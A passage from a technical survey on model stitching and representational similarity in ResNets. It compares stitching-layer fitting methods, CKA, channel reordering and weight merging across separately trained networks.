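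A 1×1 convolution followed by another convolution amounts to a single convolution. In a network without shortcuts, the convolution after the cut could therefore absorb the stitching layer, apart from small effects at the edges of the grid, and the stitched network would have the same architecture as the two originals. Bansal and colleagues make this argument for convolutional networks in general, but it doesn't fully cover ResNets. An ordinary shortcut has no weights that could absorb the stitching layer, so in a ResNet the layer adds a little to the architecture.

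### Task loss matching and direct matching

Researchers fit the map in two main ways. In task loss matching, they run training images through the whole stitched network, compute the classification loss, and backpropagate it through the frozen top layers to the stitching layer, the only layer whose weights change. Bansal and colleagues use this method. Csiszárik and colleagues use the top model's class probabilities as the target instead of the correct labels, so the stitched network learns to imitate the top model, including its mistakes. They also tried the correct labels and found that the results agreed closely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still trains 1×1 convolutions with either target.

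Direct matching ignores the classification loss and makes the mapped activations as close as possible to the top model's own. Because the map is the same at every position, each position of each image can count as a separate example. Let X hold the bottom model's activations, with one row per position per image and one column per channel, and let Y hold the top model's. The task is to find the M that minimizes ‖XM − Y‖. The least-squares solution is

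M = X⁺Y

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ when no channel is a linear combination of the others. Adding a column of ones to X provides the constants b. This takes one calculation and no training.

Treating positions as examples also avoids a problem with very wide layers, where some linear map can turn almost any layer into any other. In the first stage of ResNet-38 (1×), 10,000 images give over ten million examples, each with only 16 values. A map with so few weights can't fit that many examples unless the two layers are related.

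A stricter version of direct matching, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. Its solution comes from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection U, a set of stretches Σ, and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. Leaving out the stretches gives

M = UVᵀ

For example, suppose two inputs have activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the bottom model, and (0, 6) and (1, 0) in the top model. The channels have swapped places, and one is three times as strong in the top model. Least squares fits both changes exactly. Procrustes can swap the channels but can't rescale them, so it maps (2, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 6).

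CKA is also unaffected by these rotations, but it can't replace Procrustes for fitting the map. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that rotating the mapped activations doesn't change CKA, while the top model works with only some of those rotations. A map with the highest possible CKA could therefore still be useless for joining the two networks.

Direct matching also has a weakness, because it penalizes an error in a channel the later layers ignore as much as an equal error in one they depend on. Lenc and Vedaldi saw this effect in a related experiment, fitting maps to undo the change in AlexNet's activations when an image is upside down. From the third layer on, direct matching reproduced the activations more closely, but task loss matching gave a much lower classification error. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching also did clearly worse than task loss matching at several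 cuts in ResNet-20. On Tiny-10, the small network without shortcuts, they improved direct matching by giving strong activations more weight, so accuracy there seems to depend more on matching strong activations than weak ones.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a method between the two. It reports that a close match at the cut doesn't guarantee similar activations at the end of the network. It first fits the map to reproduce the top model's final features, which takes the later layers into account without using labels, and then continues with task loss matching.

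### Starting from least squares

Task loss matching can fail if it starts from a random map. The gradient reaches the map only through the top model's frozen nonlinear layers, and a random map gives those layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Training can then get stuck at a poor map that no small change improves. Least squares fitting can't get stuck this way, and its solution is a better starting point because it already gives the top layers roughly the activations they would receive in their own network.

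Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 random starts with 50 least-squares starts for joining two Tiny-10 networks. Most random starts led to similar accuracy, but some got stuck, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. A good start makes a high penalty more informative, because the penalty is less likely to come from a failed fit. It also doesn't need much data. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, computed theirs from 100 training images. However, the start doesn't restrict where training ends, and they argue that task loss matching can still make quite different layers look alike.

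### Checking that the map isn't doing the work

A low penalty is evidence about the bottom model only if that model's layers, rather than the stitching layer, supply the useful features. Bansal and colleagues ran several controls to check whether they do.

The stitching layer between two ResNet-18s trained from different random starts was tested with convolution kernels of 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9. Larger kernels can combine neighbouring positions and have many more weights. With 512 channels, a 9×9 kernel has about 21 million weights, nearly twice as many as the whole ResNet-18. Kernel size made little difference to the test error, so the results don't depend on a particular choice of kernel. But a larger kernel can't improve much on a 1×1 map that already works well. Trying the larger kernels on an untrained bottom model would be a harder test of whether they can create features themselves.

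Another control shows why the top model has to stay frozen. Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and trained all the later layers from scratch. After this full fine-tuning, accuracy could be too similar to tell the untrained early layers from trained ones, because the later layers could learn to compensate for poor input. Good accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that two representations are alike.

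The most direct control is to stitch an untrained bottom model to a trained top model. If the map could learn the task by itself, the penalty would be low at every cut. In Bansal and colleagues' ResNet-18s, the penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so the map alone cannot explain successful stitches deep in the network.

When the networks were joined at one of the first few layers, however, the untrained network could also be stitched with little loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a trained network's early layers behave much like random ones, and they report that CKA between the two is also high there. But pixel similarity between input images inflates CKA in these layers.

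Another explanation is that the map itself could rebuild trained filters from random ones. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) proves that a 1×1 convolution after a layer of filters is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the originals. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and ResNet-18 starts with 64 filters. Sixty-four random filters almost certainly include 27 linearly independent ones, and weighted sums of those can produce any 3×3 filter. The map could therefore rebuild the trained filters exactly if it came directly after the first convolution. The cuts come after a ReLU, so the argument holds only approximately, and it weakens as more random nonlinear layers come before the cut.

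This makes a low penalty at an early cut ambiguous. The two trained networks may have learned the same early features, or the map may have built the features the top model uses from whatever filters were available. As with CKA, the right baseline is an untrained network, so the penalty for a trained bottom model should be compared with the penalty for an untrained one at the same cut.

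## Do layers from separately trained ResNets work in each other's place?

In most experiments, a network that combines the early layers of one ResNet with the late layers of another, trained from a different seed, classifies almost as well as either original. This is true even of pairs of ResNet-164s, although Nguyen and colleagues measured very low CKA between seeds in networks of that depth.

### Different seeds

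For each of several architectures, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks from different random initializations and stitched them together at a series of cuts on CIFAR-10. The ResNets were ResNet-18 at 0.5×, 1× and 2× width, and ResNet-164. At every cut, the stitched network's error stayed close to that of the two originals, rising by at most about 3 percentage points.

A penalty of 3 points is small compared with a failed stitch, which can leave a CIFAR-10 network with 90% error, the same as random guessing. But it would still add 300 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, of which the ResNet-164s that Nguyen and colleagues trained misclassify about 560.

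Stitching worked about as well when the two networks were trained on disjoint sets of images, so the features that make their layers interchangeable can't depend on both networks having seen the same images.

Csiszárik and colleagues ran a similar test on the thinner ResNet-20, using pairs that differed in both initial weights and data order. On average over ten runs, task loss matching brought the stitched networks close to the top model's accuracy at nearly every cut. The worst cut was right after the first convolution, where accuracy dropped by about 18 points, to about 80% of the top model's.

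The first cut is surprisingly the worst, since even an untrained ResNet-18 can supply the first few layers with little loss. The number of filters may explain this. ResNet-18 starts with 64 filters, enough for weighted sums of them to produce any 3×3 filter. ResNet-20 has only 16, which cover at most 16 of the 27 dimensions that a filter's weights span. Csiszárik and colleagues made this cut before the ReLU, where a 1×1 convolution can produce only weighted sums. If the top model's filters lie partly outside those 16 dimensions, no stitching layer can rebuild them exactly. This explanation is an inference, but it would be easy to test by widening only the first convolution of ResNet-20.

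Accuracy can also hide changes in individual predictions. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared the stitched network's class probabilities with the top model's own, image by image. If g and h are the two lists of probabilities for an image, their agreement is

agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

For example, if the top model gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the stitched network gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, both predict "cat", but the agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71.

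They joined the top layers of one ResNet-18 to the bottom layers of each of three models trained from other seeds, cutting after the first convolution and after each of the eight blocks. As more layers came from the bottom model, the stitched network's agreement with the top model fell roughly steadily from 100% towards the two original networks' agreement with each other. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at higher resolution. So the stitched network's predictions shift towards the bottom model's as it uses more of that model's layers.

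### The stitching connectivity conjecture

Bansal and colleagues call two networks of the same architecture stitching-connected if they can be stitched at every layer with a low penalty. Suppose A and B are two ResNet-18s. Replacing the first block of A with B's, then the first two, then the first three, and so on gives a sequence

S₀, S₁, S₂, …, S_L

that starts at A and ends at B. Each network in between takes all its layers from A or B, except for the stitching layer. The two networks are stitching-connected if every network in the sequence has a test loss comparable to A's.

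They conjecture that this holds for almost all pairs of networks that have the same architecture and are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with independent seeds and independent training sets drawn from the same distribution. The conjecture is informal, since it applies to "natural" architectures and data and gives no threshold for a low penalty.

Stitching connectivity is related to an older idea called mode connectivity, which means that a path of low loss, usually curved, joins two trained networks in weight space. Stitching connectivity instead gives a short series of separate networks. Each is easy to interpret because it consists of the first layers of one network followed by the remaining layers of the other.

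Many solutions fit the training images equally well, so if the conjecture is true, training must tend to find those whose hidden layers are compatible.

Bansal and colleagues tested two initializations per architecture, which isn't enough to show that almost all pairs behave alike. Csiszárik and colleagues add repeated runs, but their result after the first convolution is a possible counterexample, since a penalty of about 18 points isn't low. A failed fit could also produce a penalty that high. But if the cause is too few filters, no better linear map exists at that cut, and the conjecture would need to exclude very thin layers.

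### Different widths

Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18s at 0.25×, 1× and 2× the standard width (16, 64 and 128 initial channels). Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not vice versa. This supports the "Anna Karenina" view, in which stronger networks learn better versions of the same features, over the alternative that wide networks learn features narrow ones can't use.

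Part of the asymmetry follows from linear algebra. When a layer with 16 channels feeds one with 128, every output of the stitching layer is a weighted sum of the same 16 inputs. The activations then vary along at most 16 directions in the 128-channel space, so the top of the wide model can't receive everything its own earlier layers would supply. In the other direction, the stitching layer only has to find 16 useful combinations of 128 channels.

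A gain at the last cut is also weak evidence of compatibility. Only the narrow network's final classifier remains there, so the stitched network is nearly the wide network with a new last layer. It should be more accurate than the narrow network whether or not their hidden layers are compatible. A low penalty at an early cut is better evidence, because the narrow network's own blocks then have to process the wide network's features. The penalties at early cuts were small, though untrained layers can also work there.

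Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of equally wide ResNet-20s at 1×, 2×, 3× and 4× width, again with ten runs each. Relative accuracy was already very high at 1× for most cuts and rose with width. The original networks also improved, from 91.95% accuracy at 1× to 94.77% at 4×, so the stitched networks' absolute accuracy rose too.

This matches Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA between seeds rises with width in an eight-layer network. But a width of 4× is well below the 10× at which ResNet-38 has a block structure and its layers have very low CKA between seeds. It is unknown whether stitching also gets worse at that width.

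### Different depths

In these experiments, both networks had the same number of blocks, and each cut joined layers in the same position. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with four stages of one or two blocks. The networks ranged in depth from ResNet-10 to ResNet-18, and all had over 90% accuracy. The researchers then stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the bottom model to every block of the top model.

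Layers in different stages have grids of different sizes, so the stitching layer also had to resize the grid. To shrink the grid, it used a convolution that combines each patch of 2×2 or more positions into one. To enlarge it, the stitching layer copied each value into several positions and then applied a 1×1 convolution.

Hernandez and colleagues expected each layer to work in place of one or two layers in the other network, those at about the same depth. In a grid of accuracies for all pairs of layers, this would appear as a bright diagonal. Instead, the whole triangle on one side of the diagonal was bright, with accuracy close to 90%. If a bottom model has I blocks and a top model has J, layer i of the bottom model worked in place of layer j of the top model whenever

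j/J ≤ i/I

For example, the third of ResNet-10's four blocks is 75% of the way through the network. Its output can replace the output of any of the first six of ResNet-18's eight blocks. ResNet-18's remaining layers then repeat some of the processing ResNet-10 has already done, but they can still classify the image. An early layer can't replace a much later one, presumably because a single linear map can't compute what the skipped blocks compute.

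The pattern also appeared in both directions between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, where the proportional rule was clearer because the depths differ more. Untrained networks gave low accuracy except at joins near the start when the bottom model was untrained and joins near the end when the top model was untrained.

The resizing can't easily explain the triangle. Joining an earlier layer to a later one with a smaller grid uses a more powerful stitching layer, because its convolution combines several positions, yet accuracy was lower in that direction.

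These results for layers at the same relative depth agree with the CKA maps of ResNets without a block structure, where those layers match best. But unlike CKA, stitching accuracy can't show which layers correspond. If the last block of one network works in place of every block of another, a successful stitch shows only that the borrowed layer supplies enough information for classification.

Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may retain most of the information in the image, or at least the class information, so the stitching layer only has to pass it on. Or the stitching layer may produce activations that the top model doesn't normally receive but still classifies correctly. Their tests didn't settle which explanation is correct.

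These results also don't show that a layer from a very deep network would work in a shallow one. ResNet-34 is still shallow compared with ResNet-110 and ResNet-164, where the block structure appears at 1× width.

### Where CKA and stitching disagree

Several studies measured CKA and stitching on the same or closely related ResNets.

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets from two seeds (Csiszárik and colleagues) | 0.92 on average, after the stitching layer | Close to the top model's accuracy at most cuts |
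| ResNet-18 (0.25×) and ResNet-18 (2×) (Bansal and colleagues) | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wide bottom models improve narrow top models |
| ResNet-18 trained with and without labels (Bansal and colleagues) | 0.35 to 0.9 | Penalty of up to 3 points |
| ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images (Bansal and colleagues) | As low as 0 | More training data in the bottom model improves the top model |

The two measures agree for small ResNets that differ only in seed, but they diverge as the networks' training differs more. Bansal and colleagues stitched ordinary networks to networks trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network, without labels, to recognize two altered versions of the same photograph. Only a final linear classifier learned from the labels. Stitching worked in both directions, with penalties in the same range as for two seeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the representations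 differ mainly in directions that don't matter for classification.

The experiment that varied the amount of training data shows the largest disagreement. Bansal and colleagues trained bottom models on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched them to a top model trained on 10,000. (In their appendix, they describe the top model as trained on 5,000.) At the first few cuts, all three bottom models performed about equally well. In the middle of the network, accuracy fell quickly as the bottom model's training set shrank, while the bottom model trained on 25,000 images gave higher accuracy than the top model's own layers. Yet the lowest CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images was 0.

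A block structure could explain that score, since small training sets can produce one even in networks of moderate size. Bansal and colleagues don't report whether the network trained on 5,000 images had one. Their ResNet-18s trained on all of CIFAR-10 probably didn't, even at 2× width, because a layer inside a block structure would be unlikely to score 0.7 or more with a layer from a much narrower network.

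CKA can also fall while a stitched network improves. Csiszárik and colleagues initialized a stitching layer in Tiny-10 networks with the least-squares solution, then trained it further with task loss matching. As the stitched network's loss fell, CKA between the mapped activations and the top model's own activations fell too.

They showed something similar by stitching a ResNet at 3× width to itself. The stitching layer began as the identity map, which leaves the network unchanged. They then trained it to lower CKA while keeping the classification loss low. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. Like Davari and colleagues, they deliberately optimized the CKA score, so the experiment shows that CKA can fall this far with little change in accuracy, but not that this happens between ordinary seeds.

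CKA can still help predict which layers can be joined. *StitchNet* (2023) describes classifiers of cats and dogs built from fragments of pretrained networks. Those with CKA above 0.9 were accurate, but so were some with lower scores.

A larger test supports the link between similarity and stitching. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, trained a network to predict how similar two layers are from the weights that produce them, without running any images. Its training targets included CKA and several other measures, but no stitching results. They then fixed a top model and used the predictor to choose five of 20 possible joins to other networks, drawn from ResNets of many widths and depths. They fitted stitching layers only for those five. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave lower penalties than the other selection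 methods they tried, and came close to the result of fitting all 20. Because the predictor learned from several measures, the experiment doesn't show how well CKA alone would have done.

### Two different sets of ResNet-164s

The most striking disagreement between CKA and stitching, on large ResNets from different seeds, comes from results on different networks. Bansal and colleagues say that CKA between two initializations can be 0 while the stitching penalty stays within 3 points, but they take the low CKA from Nguyen and colleagues' networks and the penalty from their own. They report no CKA for the ResNet-164s they stitched, and Nguyen and colleagues stitched none of theirs. The two groups also trained their ResNet-164s differently.

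| | Stitched networks (Bansal and colleagues) | Networks compared with CKA (Nguyen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 64,000 | About 117,000 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 | 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 |
| Learning rate schedule | Two sudden drops, each to a fifth | Gradual decrease along a cosine curve |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0001 | 0.001 or 0.005 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at least five times higher in the stitched networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that a network's response to plain backgrounds kept growing when they trained it with very small steps, so larger steps might have weakened or even prevented the block structure in the stitched ResNet-164s. The weight penalties differ too, and their effect on the block structure is unclear.

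None of the studies covered here reports both CKA and stitching between seeds for a network known to have a block structure. Athanasiadis and colleagues used both measures on the same ResNet-18s from different seeds, but they didn't look for a block structure, and an 18-layer network of standard width trained on all of CIFAR-10 is unlikely to have one.

### How both results could hold for large ResNets

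Two ResNet-164s might stitch well even if the CKA between their block structures is very low. The following explanation is an inference that no study has tested directly.

Linear CKA weights images by the size of their activations, so a few images with very large activations can determine the score. Those images barely affect the stitched network's accuracy, which counts every image equally, as long as the stitching layer keeps their large activations from disturbing the top model.

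For example, suppose each network has a layer with two channels. The first channel is 30 for images with a certain background color and 0 for all others. That color is blue in the bottom model and white in the top model. The second channel is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles in both models.

| Image | Bottom model | After the stitching layer | Top model's own layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, ordinary background | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
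| Vehicle, ordinary background | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Vehicle, blue background | 30, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Animal, white background | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 30, 1 |

The stitching layer multiplies the first channel by 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The top model then receives its usual activations for every image except those with white backgrounds.

Now suppose there are 1,000 images, ten with blue backgrounds and ten with white ones, and that each background and the whole set contain equal numbers of animals and vehicles. After centering, the first channel has a sum of squares of 8,910 in each network, and the second has 1,000. The second channels match perfectly, but CKA between the two layers is only

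(1,000² + 90²) / (8,910² + 1,000²) ≈ 0.01

No image has both backgrounds, so the first channels are slightly negatively correlated, which is where the 90² comes from. Even after the stitching layer removes the blue response, CKA with the top model's layer is only about 0.11, because the white response is still missing. But at most ten images can change class, so the penalty can't exceed 1 percentage point.

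This can work in a real network only if three conditions hold. First, the dominant response must occupy a direction in channel space that the stitching layer can shrink without losing useful information. This seems plausible for a plain background, which produces the same response at most positions. Second, the top model must classify well without its own dominant component. Nguyen and colleagues deleted blocks from inside the block structure with little effect, but they kept the shortcuts, which carry the component forward, so this condition remains untested. Third, the rest of the two representations must match. CKA between seeds was higher after training with the first-component penalty, which offers some support for this.

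Csiszárik and colleagues also provide some indirect support for the idea that the directions most important to later layers are not always the ones that dominate CKA. When they limited the stitching layer to a few directions, task loss matching did better than keeping the directions with the most variance.

The argument is stronger for deep networks than for wide ones. In a batch of 128 test images, Nguyen and colleagues found two dominant images in a ResNet-164 (1×) and 14 in a ResNet-38 (10×). If the top model misclassified all its own dominant images after stitching and no others, the penalty would be at most about 1.6 points for the ResNet-164 and 11 for the ResNet-38. A low penalty between two ResNet-38s at 10× width would therefore be better evidence that the top model doesn't need its dominant component than a low penalty between two ResNet-164s at 1× width.

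## How simple a map is enough to align two seeds

The stitching layers in most of these experiments could mix all the bottom model's channels, so their success supports only the loosest sense of "the same", namely that one network can use the other's layer. Researchers test stricter senses by restricting the map, for example to a rotation or a reordering of the channels.

### Single neurons and groups of neurons

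Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for one-to-one counterparts between channels. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet (not a ResNet) on ImageNet from different random starts, and the copies reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. For each layer, they computed the correlation between every channel in one network and every channel in another, across images and grid positions. They then matched each channel with its most correlated partner, even if that partner was already matched. They also tried a stricter matching that used each partner only once.

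Even when each filter could be matched with any filter in the other network, the correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so only some filters had a close counterpart. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

The two ways of pairing agreed for most channels. Where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of channels for the same purpose. If one network represents faces with six filters and another with five, one-to-one pairing matches the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. The two sets of filters could still carry the same information, but reordering them would not reveal it.

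*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) matched groups of neurons between networks. Two groups match if every neuron in each group is close to a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. For example, if one network has neurons a and b and the other has a + b and a − b, the two pairs match even though no single neurons do. Wang and colleagues found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers, which is hard to reconcile with the success of stitching.

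The measure itself may be part of the reason. Suppose one network has two unrelated, equally strong neurons, a and b, and the other has a + b and an unrelated neuron c. The second network's closest approximation to a is half of a + b, which misses by 71% of a's size, and the same holds for b. If the tolerance is 50%, a and b both drop out. Then a + b has nothing left to match and drops out too, so the largest match is empty even though the networks share one of their two directions. A reply, *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019), also disputes the measure.

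### One order for a whole stage

Reordering channels is more restricted in a ResNet than in AlexNet, because each block adds its output to its input channel by channel. The table shows two channels passing through two blocks, where x₁ = x₀ + f₁ and x₂ = x₁ + f₂. When we swap a block's input channels, we also swap its incoming weights, so the block computes the same numbers as before.

| | Original order | Everything swapped | Everything swapped except f₂ |
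|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| f₁ | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| x₁ | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| f₂ | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| x₂ | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

If the second block keeps its old order, x₂ becomes (4, 4), which isn't a reordering of (6, 2). The same argument applies to every later block, so all the blocks in a stage have to share one order. Only the channels between a block's two convolutions can be reordered independently, because no shortcut adds to them.

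The first stage of ResNet-38 has 13 convolutions, counting the one before the first block. Each could have its own channel order if there were no shortcuts, but the shortcuts leave only seven orders to choose, one for the shared channels and one inside each of the six blocks. Li and colleagues could pick the best order for each layer separately, whereas a valid reordering of a ResNet must keep the same order for the shared channels after every block. If channel 3 of one network corresponds to channel 8 of the other after the first block but to channel 11 after the fifth, no valid reordering can match both.

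### Merging two networks

A demanding test of reordering is to average the weights of two networks. This should work only if the channels in the same position do roughly the same job. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced three methods for finding a suitable order. They reorder network B to resemble network A, which doesn't change what B computes, and then move along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

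θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · π(θ_B)

Here π is the reordering and t runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its two ends, (1 − t) · loss(A) + t · loss(B). Without reordering, the networks in between usually perform far worse than either original. With reordering, Ainsworth and colleagues merged independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a barrier of zero, which they believe nobody had done before. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, just as Csiszárik and colleagues' stitched ResNet-20s improved with width. But Ainsworth and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that reordering always brings two solutions into the same low-loss region.

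The result didn't carry over directly to ordinary ResNets. On a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, an earlier reordering method had left a barrier of 16%. *REPAIR* (2022) traces such failures to a loss of variance. If two matched channels have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times the original. It stays the same if r is 1, but falls to 75% if r is 0.5. Each layer of the merged network passes a weakened signal to the next, so later layers receive activations on a scale they weren't trained for.

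The remedy is to rescale and shift each channel. As *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) describes it, a few passes over the training data are enough to estimate each channel's mean and standard deviation in both originals, and the merged network's channels are then adjusted to have values interpolated between the two. This cut the ResNet-18's barrier from 16% to 1.5%. The paper acknowledges that the correction goes beyond pure reordering, and concludes that it seems necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalization, an alternative to batch normalization.

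A barrier of 1.5% is good evidence that many channels have approximate counterparts, but it doesn't show that the counterparts match closely. Variance collapses only when matched channels are imperfectly correlated, so the need for a correction is a sign that the match is loose. The merged network's features may also differ from those of both originals.

To merge more than two networks, Ainsworth and colleagues' method aligns each network in turn with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be a poor network, for the same reason that two unaligned networks can't be averaged. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results the same way, so eight networks take three rounds.

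### Stitching with reordering and scaling only

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which changes to a layer leave a ReLU network's output unchanged. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so reordering the channels before or after it gives the same result. Scaling by a positive number also works, since ReLU(2x) = 2 · ReLU(x) and halving the next layer's weights cancels the factor of 2.

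Rotations before the ReLU don't have this property. Suppose one image gives a layer the values (1, −1) and another gives it (2, −2). The ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are still different. If we first rotate the values as in the earlier example, replacing a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, they become about (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83). The ReLU then sets all four values to zero, and no later layer can recover the difference.

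Two networks that differ only by these built-in symmetries should therefore stitch perfectly with a map that only reorders and rescales channels. In a layer with 64 channels, such a map consists of an order and 64 scales, while an unrestricted one has 4,096 weights. Orders are discrete, so gradient descent can't search them directly. Godfrey and colleagues instead first trained a matrix of non-negative numbers in which every row and column sums to 1. They then rounded it to the nearest reordering and updated the later layers' batch normalization statistics. This search may miss the best order, so the measured penalties are upper limits on the penalties with the best order.

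Godfrey and colleagues trained 100 networks from different seeds for each of three architectures, and drew random pairs from them to stitch.

| Architecture | Average accuracy | Pairs | Penalty with reordering and scaling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrtle CNN (five layers, no shortcuts) | 91.3% | 32 | Under about 10 points at all but one layer |
| ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 16 | Much higher than for the Myrtle CNN, especially in later layers |
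| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 16 | Generally lower than for ResNet-20 |

The penalty is relative to the average accuracy of the two networks instead of the top model's, a choice that matters little when the networks differ only in seed. An unrestricted map nearly restored the Myrtle CNN's original accuracy. Reordering and scaling therefore account for much of the difference between seeds in this network, but a clear gap remains.

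Reordering also works better than other maps of similar size. A rank-1 map, which passes on only one weighted sum of the input channels, has 127 free parameters in a 64-channel layer, about twice as many as the 64 scales. It did considerably worse than reordering on the Myrtle CNN, and worse on ResNet-20 at cuts between blocks.

Inside a ResNet block, the penalties were higher, and the restricted map did worse than every alternative on ResNet-20. This is expected because a map there misses the signal in the shortcut. At one such cut near the end of ResNet-18, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, and Godfrey and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. Penalties rose inside blocks even with an unrestricted map, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues reported very similar results inside and between blocks. The two groups may disagree because they trained their stitching layers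 differently.

ReLUs also appear to make individual channels easier to interpret. Godfrey and colleagues found that fewer channels of a ResNet-50 responded to a recognizable concept after they rotated the activations. In a version of the network without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation didn't lower the number. If training tends to line features up with channels, that could make individual channels match across two seeds more often than chance would predict.

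### Rotations and sparse maps

Csiszárik and colleagues fitted rotations by direct matching, which uses least squares and ignores the classification loss. At later layers, the best rotation or reflection gave the same accuracy as the best unrestricted linear map, so allowing stretching and shearing added little. But direct matching did worse than task loss matching at several layers. A rotation can therefore equal the best least-squares map and still do worse than the best stitch.

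They also tested maps between a reordering and a full mixture by adding a penalty that pushes the map's weights towards zero. On Tiny-10, the small network without shortcuts, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply once about 80% to 90% of the weights were zero, while task loss matching kept more of its accuracy. In a 64-channel layer, a map with 90% of its weights at zero uses about six inputs per output channel on average. A pure reordering uses one, with 98.4% of its weights at zero. Many channels thus seem to correspond to small mixtures of channels in the other network. Li and colleagues had found something similar in AlexNet, where they could predict one network's channels from only a few channels of another.

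### Three kinds of map on the same ResNets

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared reordering, rotation and unrestricted linear maps. They trained pairs of ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s from different seeds on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, along with two VGG networks. To keep the matrices small, they used only the activation at the centre of each channel's grid. They fitted each map on four fifths of the images and used the rest to measure the average correlation between the mapped channels and the other network's channels.

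All three scores were highest in the first layers and fell with depth. Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, while reordering scored clearly lower. Kapoor and colleagues tested the maps on images they hadn't used for fitting, so if the seeds differed by large stretches, the linear map should have scored much higher than the rotation.

A reordering score needs a baseline, since channels that all respond to brightness would correlate no matter how we paired them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore applied a random rotation to one network's activations and searched for the best reordering again. The rotation preserves the distances between the images' activations but removes any special role the individual channels had.

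| Network | Reordering score, lowest and highest layer | After a random rotation | Advantage of the original channels, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.22, 0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.20, 0.72 | 0.15, 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.23, 0.79 | 0.14, 0.74 | 3% to 181% |

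Kapoor and colleagues describe the last column as a drop in alignment, but a positive score can't drop by 202% and stay positive. The percentages must be relative to the rotated score, so 202% means the original channels scored about three times as high as the rotated ones.

They conclude that seeds share a neuron-level coordinate system and that their neurons correspond strongly one-to-one. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The original channels did better than random mixtures of channels in almost every layer, but a score of 0.83 is weak evidence of one-to-one matches if the mixtures also score 0.83. At the low end, a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of a channel's variance. The paper's remark that deep layers still align above 0.5 can't apply to reordering, since each ResNet has a layer at 0.25 or below. Using only the centre of the grid may lower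 the scores somewhat, because a feature that appears slightly to one side counts as a mismatch.

Vision transformers showed no such advantage, and their reordering scores stayed about the same after a random rotation. This fits Godfrey and colleagues' account, since transformer blocks don't end in a ReLU.

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the rotation score during training. Nearly all the eventual alignment appeared within the first pass through the data, long before accuracy peaked, and the earliest layers were already well aligned before training. They attribute this more to the images and architecture that both networks share than to the final solution of the task. But one pass through ImageNet covers 1.28 million images, which is plenty for learning features useful for the task. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the score might miss later changes that matter for classification.

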